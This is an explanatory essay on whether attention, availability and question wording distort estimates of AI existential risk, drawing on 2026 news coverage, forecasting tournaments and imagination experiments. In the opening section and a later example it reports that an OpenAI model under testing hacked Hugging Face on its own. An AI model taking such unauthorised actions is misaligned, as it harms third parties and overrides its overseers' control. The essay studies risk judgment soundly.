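# Does focusing on catastrophic scenarios make them seem more likely? How to check an estimate of existential risk for salience, availability and motivated pessimism

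## The question and the ideas it rests on

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Until September 2026, the term was used mostly by AI researchers and the people who argue with them. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), then posted that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning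 AI smarter than the smartest humans. The estimate was his own, not the company's, and he rated the risk from current models as low, as Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'*.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried as *America's great AI freakout has begun*. The opinion was old. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, had already put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%. Other employees had also quit over similar fears, one from OpenAI by 2024 and one from Anthropic in February 2026, but only Coxon's message reached a wide audience, according to Understanding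 AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. There was some real news too, because in July an AI model that OpenAI was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) misstated Hubinger's forecast by cutting its time frame to less than half of what he had given.

Commentators soon asked how this was affecting people's judgment. Soumaya Keynes, in a Financial Times column that Al Bayan (2026) ran in Arabic and El Cronista in Spanish, advised readers to pause when talk of p(doom) increases, because people overestimate highly visible threats. Keynes added that the same bias could lower their estimates, since rogue AI agents have not hacked the reader's own inbox and nobody has lived through a human extinction. The investment writer Joe Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't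 the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, worried about complacency. Wiggins imagined a cheap new kind of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and expected most people to hold off on using it. People associate the word "nuclear" with bombs and meltdowns but think of AI as a handy everyday tool, so a similar percentage for AI leaves them calm. Neither writer had data on which way the public's estimates moved in September, and both effects could have occurred in the same week in different people.

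### What a probability means for a one-off event

A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen. A probability of 10% means the person thinks the event is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Forecasts of repeated events can be checked by counting outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred mornings, it should rain on about ten of those days. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way because it could happen only once. The psychologist Philip Tetlock recommends keeping forecasts honest by tying each prediction to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that this method works poorly when the prediction is the death of all humans.

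Consistency still rules some numbers out. The probability someone gives to extinction within ten years cannot exceed the probability they give to extinction within fifty, and their probabilities that it will and will not happen must add up to 1. But 0.1% and 40% can both meet these requirements. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) quotes Hinton telling CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data back the 10%. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders heard it much as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of catastrophe before takeoff.

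We can still check how the person arrived at the number. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) wrote at the end of *Availability* that the "true" probability of a unique event is unknowable, but that the mental shortcuts people use to judge it bias the answer in knowable ways. If we know which shortcut a person used, we may therefore be able to tell whether their estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

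### Availability and salience

In that paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, a person might guess the divorce rate in a town by thinking of acquaintances who have divorced. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

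Spelling is a clear example, because people can recall words by their first letter much more easily than by their third. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often in the first or the third position in English words. All five are more common in the third position, but 105 of the 152 people chose the first for most of the letters. The median guess for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third. In another version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

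Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems too unusual for past history to help, people construct scenarios, stories that lead from the present to the event, and judge its probability by how plausible the stories are or how easily they come to mind. One compelling story can make the event seem probable, while an event for which no reasonable story comes to mind seems impossible or nearly so. The heuristic can therefore lead people who easily imagine extinction scenarios to overestimate the risk, and people who can't to underestimate it.

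In their everyday examples, a driver who passes an overturned car thinks for a while that an accident is more likely, and a moviegoer who sees an accidental nuclear war begin on screen feels the same about a real one. They also proposed that continued preoccupation with an outcome may make it seem more likely, and that people are preoccupied with extremely good or bad outcomes. People who work on existential risk face nearly the same criticism, but in 1973 the idea was a conjecture. The paper's ten studies covered subjects such as letters, committees and pairs of words, and its discussion of scenarios includes no experiment. Yudkowsky (2008) applied the heuristic to global risks, but how far it holds there has to be judged from experiments done after the 1973 paper.

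Salience is how strongly something draws attention, whatever its probability. A shark warning at a beach is more salient than the drive there, though for most visitors the drive is more dangerous. Salience can increase availability because people tend to remember what draws their attention, but they don't always remember it for long. A fire drill at noon is highly salient but may be forgotten by dinner.

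In September, The Wall Street Journal reported two cases in which availability may have affected how people saw the AI threat, in opposite directions. A worship leader at a church in Miami told the minister that the threat "feels next level because it's everywhere in the press now", a reason based on the amount of coverage. Sean Byrnes, who coaches technology executives, spoke to about a dozen chief executives at an event and found that none took the threat to humanity seriously. He thought this was because they see AI's blunders up close. If that is right (it is one coach's impression), availability lowered their estimates, because the examples they recalled most easily were of AI making mistakes.

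### Motives

People can also lean toward a conclusion because it is useful or comforting to believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Motivated pessimism means judging a bad outcome more likely than the evidence warrants because the judgment serves some purpose. For example, a student might insist that they failed an exam partly to protect themselves from disappointment. Motivated optimism is the opposite, as when someone with chest pains decides that it must be heartburn because they don't want to spend a night in the hospital.

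In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about the subject because he feared the duties that might follow. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He had once left Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* unread after hearing that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian. His motive kept him away from the arguments rather than distorting how he read them, which is harder to notice because a person who has never looked into a question does not feel biased about it.

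On the pessimists' side, Harford lists attention and reputation among the reasons people make forecasts. The Big Technology article *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* mentions the podcast appearances, book deals and jobs open to those who speak out against AI companies. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are "wishful" because desire shapes them, and wondered whether some of the people who issue warnings believe them. An insincere warning differs from a wishful prediction, because someone who states a number for effect without believing it has misreported their estimate but may have reasoned well in private.

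### When an effect of attention counts as a distortion

People also learn by paying attention to a subject, so a change in someone's estimate after a month of reading doesn't by itself show whether the estimate has been distorted. New facts or arguments from the reading should change the estimate in whichever direction they point, but any change without them is distortion.

Probability theory makes the standard exact. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

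odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose a reader puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and then learns of an incident they think is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. The odds become 3 to 49, or about 5.8%. The reader then watches six more reports of the same incident. Those reports would have followed the incident in either kind of world, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate should stay at 5.8%. If it rises to 10%, the evidence does not support the increase of about four percentage points.

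Arguments fit the formula less neatly than incidents do, since a new argument may only show what follows from facts the person already had. But a new argument can still be a good reason to change an estimate. Gowers describes the debate as layered, with the objections that come to mind first, then the standard replies, then the replies to those replies. In a conversation recorded in January 2025, he mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places his arguments from that time in the first layer, the kind that make people who have thought properly about the subject roll their eyes. If his estimate changed as he read further, the arguments he read gave him a reason to change it.

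By this standard, the same post could inform one reader and merely agitate another. A reader who had never heard of p(doom) learned from Hubinger that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company thinks extinction within a decade is more than 10% likely and sees no plan to prevent it. That testimony deserves some weight. A reader who had followed the field for years already knew that people in Hubinger's position talk this way, and so had much less reason to change their estimate. Hearing the same post retold many times gave neither reader any further evidence.

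Critics make a related complaint about the insiders. Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*, write that many AI executives and researchers held their dire beliefs before the technology had shown its power. They quote Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who was at Oxford when many of these fears took shape there, as saying that too many thinkers read every event in light of a story more than a decade old. Holding a belief early is not a fault, and a prediction that later events bear out deserves credit. The complaint has force if the people who held these beliefs would also have taken the opposite news as confirmation, because then the ratio in the formula is 1 and the news should not have changed their estimate.

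### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about how attention affects estimates of catastrophic risk tend to conflate three claims: that attention raises the estimate, that the raised estimate is wrong, and that the risk is therefore small. Experiments can test the first claim. The second also depends on the person's starting estimate and on what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports 5%, and someone who has never considered the matter says 0.1%. After a week of watching frightening television that contains no new information, they say 3%. The whole increase is distortion, but the new estimate is closer to what the evidence supports.

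Even when the other two claims are true, it does not follow that the risk is small. If preoccupation has pushed a researcher's estimate of the chance that everyone dies from a warranted 5% to 12%, correcting the bias still leaves a 5% chance. Finding a bias shows the direction of an error and sometimes its rough size, but the size of the risk depends on facts about AI, viruses or nuclear arsenals. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that constant focus on end-of-the-world scenarios has made things worse and that nobody needs to worry about extinction by 2030. He may be right about both, but the second claim needs its own argument. Motives do not determine the size of the risk either. Big Technology grants that whistleblowers can build careers on their warnings, and correctly adds that this does not invalidate the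 warnings.

The first step in checking an estimate is to identify the event, the deadline and how the question was asked. The second is to look for how imagination, memory, news coverage and lists of scenarios have raised or lowered the number. The next steps are to separate new evidence from repetition, examine motives and whose estimates get heard, and check the estimate against base rates (how often similar things have happened) and forecasters' track records. Fear and the decision about what to do are best kept separate from the probability until the end.

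## Fixing what is being estimated and how the number is asked for

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 60% and another puts it at 2%. They may not disagree, because the first could mean an accident that kills fifty people and the second an event that kills a tenth of humanity. We should establish which event each of them has in mind before asking whether fear or wishful thinking has distorted their estimates.

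The format of the question also matters. When researchers changed how they asked a group of college graduates about human extinction, the median answer fell by a factor of about 750,000. A bias in the respondent would have to be enormous to have the same effect, so it makes sense to check the question's format before looking for bias in the respondent.

### Five percent, or 1 in 15 million

That result comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants gave probabilities for dozens of events and debated them for four months, but neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

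*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. People still quote these figures, but they date from before the release of ChatGPT.

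The institute also asked 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US, some of the questions. Their medians were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (*#200 – Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that his first thought was that the institute could have skipped the tournament and asked random people on the internet.

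The institute then went back to the same group, this time first showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

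The gap between these numbers is absurdly large for anyone using them to make decisions. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-15-million chance means about 530.

One explanation is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. The list contained some very rare events, and the median answer for extinction landed close to the figure for the newborn president. When the institute later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number on the new list. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or only trying to say that the risk is very low. If they were only trying to say that, people had used "1 in 15 million" to mean "tiny" rather than to give a probability, and the researchers had more or less supplied the number when they wrote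 the list.

The other explanation is that the percent scale produced the first answer. Everyday percentages nearly always run from 1 to 100, and few people would think to write 0.00001%. Karger suspects that many people who give a low number don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and said maybe 15% when pressed for a number.

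Modesty can also inflate an estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a friend who is asked how likely a huge eruption at Yellowstone is within 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. That is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. When people answer in percentages, leaving what seems like reasonable room for doubt can greatly overstate the chance of a rare event.

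Both explanations could be right, and the survey can't separate them because the second round changed the scale and added the examples at the same time. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a test that could. One group would see the rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and another would answer in the 1-in-X format after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five or dying in a car accident. Tiny answers from only the first group would point to the examples as the cause, while tiny answers from only the second would point to the scale.

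The same people gave both answers, so at least one answer must be wrong by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Before the second answer, they were given facts about lightning and presidents. Those facts have no bearing on how likely humanity is to die out, so they are no reason to treat the second answer as a correction of the first.

### Would experts do the same?

As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. In the comments under the announcement, an institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that the public's estimates had dropped by six orders of magnitude, so the superforecasters' could drop by three and the experts' by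 four and both groups would still be less affected than the public.

In that example, the superforecasters' estimate would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. Their disagreement about AI would almost disappear, and both groups would rate extinction about as likely as a given person being killed by lightning in their lifetime. No one has shown that this would happen or ruled it out.

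The tournament's data are somewhat reassuring about superforecasters. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percent scale didn't stop them from writing very small numbers. I put less weight on the point about experts' considered views. A researcher who settled on "about 5%" years ago will probably repeat it in any survey, but may have originally arrived at it on a percent scale.

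AI researchers are sensitive to wording in other ways. The survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked about the timing of AI progress in two forms. One asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and the other asked for the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, so someone who says there is a 50% chance by a date 25 years away should also say 50% when asked about the next 25 years. But the form affected the answers to every prediction question, and the researchers averaged over the two. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, still used both forms and gave each respondent one of them.

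Questions about bad outcomes can be even less precise. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The median probability for "extremely bad" effects, with human extinction given as an example, was 5%. Respondents had to assume that somebody would build the technology, and "extremely bad" may include disasters that people survive, so the 5% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. A researcher who thought the chance was one in a million also had to make the other answers add up to 99.9999%, which few people would bother to do.

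A group's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, as titotal shows. For 2100, most of their answers fell between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The spread at the top is real disagreement, but some of the spread at the bottom may come from the format, since people who write 1 in 100 billion and people who write 1 in 10 million may both just mean "no".

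The tournament asked participants to predict each other's forecasts as well as the future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that, within each group, those who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower estimates of extinction risk than those who did so worst. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who understand their opponents' arguments end up less worried. The pattern could also arise if people with unusually high estimates assume that others think as they do and so predict them badly.

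### Fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

More recent figures show how much an estimate depends on the event being forecast. They come from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

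One question asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The panel also considered a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Here the institute asked for separate answers for two worlds. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

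| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same panel, asked about AI and the year 2050, gave 62%, 5% or 1% depending on the event and the assumed speed of progress. The institute describes the effect of rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which fits the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but the effect for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

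Estimates of "catastrophe" can mislead readers who don't know how the word was defined. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) reported on a survey in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. These estimates look far more pessimistic than the panel's 1% by 2030, even in the rapid world, but the survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or had "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion would therefore count even if it killed no one.

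### Five choices to make before giving a number

The first thing to define is **the outcome**. It needs a threshold that a stranger could apply and a rule for what counts as the cause. Without such a rule, it is unclear whether an attack with a virus that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help would count as an AI catastrophe or a biological one. Some members of the 2026 panel attributed more of the total risk to AI because they thought it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

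Even careful definitions leave gaps. In a later study of disagreements about AI, the institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Collapse meant that either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a case that most people would count, in which AI systems seize control, kill billions of people and run a booming economy with two million humans left alive.

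**The deadline** can change how much people seem to disagree, so a p(doom) without a date could come from either a sceptic or someone who is worried. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 36 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. Karger described a similar effect in a later study of 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes, the answers were 40% and 30%. The sceptics mostly expected trouble later, though some of the change must be due to the broader set of outcomes.

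**The condition** is whatever the estimate takes for granted. Someone who says "10%" may be assuming that AI progress continues, that governments do nothing, or that superintelligence arrives at all. To turn conditional estimates into an overall one, we weight each by the probability of its condition:

overall probability = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow)

Suppose someone shares the panel's medians for 2100 and, for simplicity, treats these two worlds as the only possibilities. If they give rapid progress a 30% chance, their overall estimate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. If they give it an 80% chance, the estimate is 8.4%. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous each world would be and still have overall estimates that differ by a factor of nearly two.

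**The scale** should be numerical. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". As the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman recounts, the report's author thought people would take this to mean "not too good", while Kennedy took it as favorable. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that numbers, with or without words, helped people tell low probabilities from high ones better than words alone did. Verbal answers are ambiguous in surveys too. One survey estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely", which could mean zero or 3%. The same researchers' next survey, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, asked for a percentage.

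No study establishes which numerical format to use for which probabilities, but a reasonable rule is to use plain percentages between about 10% and 90%, both a percentage and 1-in-X from 1% to 10% (for example, "3%, or about 1 in 33"), and only 1-in-X below 1%. Above 90%, the same rule can be applied to the chance that the event doesn't happen. When an estimate is written both ways, if one version seems right and the other seems alarming, the person hasn't settled on a number yet.

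For the smallest probabilities, a commenter in the forum thread *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests having people first pick a rough order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The commenter also suggests reading people's answers back to them. Someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for natural pandemics has implied that 80% of the biological risk is natural, which they may not believe.

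**Comparison events** come last because they are the easiest to get wrong. They don't always lower an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's answer to one question, but the comparison helped because she had some idea of how stings and lightning compare. People have a much weaker basis for comparing lightning with human extinction.

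Choosing widely spread comparisons on both sides of the estimate, before seeing the answer, can limit anchoring. The comparisons should also cover the same length of time as the estimate. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million for 1970 to 2007. At that rate, the risk from now until 2100 is about 1 in 47,000, which is the figure to compare with an estimate for the rest of the century.

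### One vague claim, rewritten

Take the sentence "AI will probably cause a catastrophe in the coming decades." It could mean any of these:

| Precise version | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% (2026) |
| If AI progress is rapid by 2030, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period by 2100. | Experts 10% (2026) |
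| By 2100, AI causes human extinction. | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% (2022) |

"Probably" fits only the first version. Someone who hears the original sentence, thinks of the third version and calls the speaker hysterical may be attacking a claim the speaker never made. A speaker makes the opposite mistake by defending the first version and then asking for the policies that the third would justify.

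### What nobody knows yet about very small probabilities

Superforecasters' track records don't help much here. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the superforecasting program was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, not to measure extreme risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved, but it still lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

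Researchers can at least test different question formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as being killed by lightning or a falling fridge, and see which format produces the most accurate estimates. Karger described an early experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats produced more accurate answers. It had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. He also didn't know whether people answer such questions more accurately when they think hard or when they give their first answer.

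It is harder to apply the lesson to extinction, which has no known frequency to check against. Karger hopes to get there gradually, for instance by asking about the chance of death by lightning in 50 years, when technology may have changed the odds. The commenter who suggested answering in steps thinks we should also find out which way people usually err. They guess that someone whose true belief is 0.000001% will often write 0.001%, because that already sounds about as unlikely as anything can be, while the reverse mistake is rare. If that's right, the very low estimates in surveys tend to be too high. This wouldn't apply to insincere answers, where people write an absurdly small number just to say no.

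## Checking the effect of imagining and explaining a scenario

People who work on existential risk spend a lot of time imagining how humanity might end and explaining to others how it could happen. So once we know which event an estimate refers to, we should ask what the person was doing before they gave it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to imagine or explain an outcome, such as an election result or an illness, and then say how likely it is. The outcome usually seems more likely afterwards, which is called the imagination effect. But the effect doesn't always appear, and in a few experiments the outcome seemed less likely afterwards.

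### Carter or Ford

Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) found that the students who had imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who had imagined a Ford victory. Some of them may have thought of good reasons for Carter to win as they pictured it, but the other group had just as much opportunity to think of reasons for Ford. Neither group had received any news, so the gap between their estimates was a distortion.

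In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match. But the two groups' predictions of the team's wins and losses did not differ.

Explaining an event has a similar effect. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories and wrote explanations of why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They thought the event more likely afterwards, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

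Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) studied events in people's own lives. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) lists their paper among experiments in which people imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease. Compared with people who hadn't imagined the event, those who had later thought it more likely that they would experience something similar.

In May and June 1993, Hirt and Markman gave 115 baseball fans detailed information about the seven teams in one division of the National League. Fans who went straight to the predictions gave the Montreal Expos a 46% chance of finishing first. Fans who first imagined that the season was over and the Expos had won, and wrote down what might explain it, gave them a 69% chance. Within this second group, those who knew more about baseball tended to give lower estimates, so knowledge seems to offer some protection against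 the effect.

### A disease that is hard to picture

Imagining something can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reprinted 2012), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues had people imagine catching a disease. The disease came to seem more likely if its symptoms were easy to picture and less likely if they were hard to picture.

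This matters for extinction because some ways it could happen are much easier to picture than others. Most people have seen a mushroom cloud on film, but few have a clear image of how software smarter than any human would kill everyone. If the disease result carries over, someone who tries to imagine an AI catastrophe and can't get past the first step may end up less worried. That would be a mistake if the difficulty only reflects the limits of their imagination, just as a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster should expect to lose even if they can't picture how.

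### Why imagining might change a probability

Psychologists have proposed several explanations. One is the availability heuristic, since an event is easier to picture once people have already done so. Another is that explaining an event creates causal links, so someone who has worked out how the Expos could win already has a chain of reasons in mind when asked how likely that is.

The third explanation comes from Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, a review of these experiments. Koehler argued that to imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. It becomes their focal hypothesis, which affects what information they look for and how they interpret it, and puts the alternatives at a disadvantage.

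If a reader imagines that AI has killed everyone by 2060, the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model looks like an early sign of the disaster. If they imagine instead that humanity is doing well in 2060, the same hack looks like the scare that made companies more careful. The hack fits both stories, but a reader who imagines only the first will count it as evidence that AI will cause extinction.

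Some of the experiments help to separate these explanations. In both of Carroll's studies, students who imagined the event and also explained it gave the same predictions as those who only imagined it. So the effect doesn't depend on writing out the causes, although the students may have thought of some. The disease experiment suggests that ease matters, because imagining the disease had opposite effects depending on how easily people could do it.

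Ease of remembering the evidence can't fully explain the effect, however. In another of their studies, Hirt and Markman gave 548 students facts about two fictional high school football teams and had most of them explain a win by one team. These students remembered more of the facts that favored that team and also rated its chances higher. Students who explained a narrow win and then a convincing win by the same team still remembered more of the facts that favored it, but their predictions no longer leaned towards it.

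The best evidence for the focal hypothesis is that merely naming an outcome can make it seem more likely. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, showed 30 students 45 pairs of words. For each pair, the students estimated what percentage of people would say the second word if asked for whatever came to mind on hearing the first. Their estimates averaged 49.6%, compared with a true average of 9.4%, and every student guessed too high overall. For one set of pairs, the students guessed about 62%, when only 4.4% of people gave the second word.

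Nobody had asked the students to imagine or explain anything. The researchers suggest that seeing the outcome makes people notice whatever in the starting condition fits it. "Bank" alone makes many people think of money, but when "river" appears next to it, the connection between the two words seems obvious. Questions such as "If AI progress is rapid, how likely is it that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity?" have the same form, a condition followed by a single named outcome. Guessing word associations is very different from forecasting a catastrophe, so I wouldn't expect a fivefold exaggeration in such forecasts. But naming the outcome in the question may still inflate the answers of people who have never written a scenario.

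### Imagining the same thing repeatedly

Most people who worry about extinction have imagined it more than once. Szpunar and Schacter tested whether repeatedly imagining an event changes how plausible it seems. They asked 30 students to list familiar people, places and objects, then combined these at random into prompts. The students used the prompts to imagine 90 pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounters that might happen within five years. The next day they imagined half of the encounters once and the other half four times, and rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5.

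De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, ran a similar experiment on events that had already happened. The students recalled episodes from their own lives and imagined how each could have gone differently. The average ratings moved in opposite directions in the two studies:

| Imagined event | Plausibility after one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant future encounter | 2.47 | 2.81 |
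| Unpleasant future encounter | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral future encounter | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Past event going better than it did | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| Past event going worse than it did | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| Neutral past event going differently | 3.93 | 3.86 |

Repeatedly imagining future events had a clear effect on plausibility only when the events were emotional, and the largest rise was for unpleasant ones. After one round, the students considered unpleasant events less plausible than neutral ones, but after four rounds the difference had disappeared. The initial difference was consistent with their other beliefs. When Szpunar and Schacter asked half of the students about their next five years, they expected only 18% of their daily experiences to be negative. A later study from the same laboratory, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*,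 also found that repetition raised plausibility.

Extinction scenarios are about as emotional and unpleasant as imagined events get, so this is a reason for concern. But the students rated whether an event could plausibly happen, not how probable it was. Szpunar and Schacter chose plausibility because they feared that such specific, invented events would all get likelihood ratings near the bottom of the scale.

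In the study of alternative pasts, repetition made the imagined pasts easier to picture and more detailed, as it had with the futures, but less plausible. Greater ease or detail therefore doesn't always make an event more believable. De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people compare an alternative past with what really happened, and notice the differences more each time. An imagined future, such as human extinction, has no real version to compare it with. A near miss from the Cold War does, so repeatedly imagining that it ended in nuclear war could make that ending seem less plausible. This is a guess, since the students imagined only events from their own lives.

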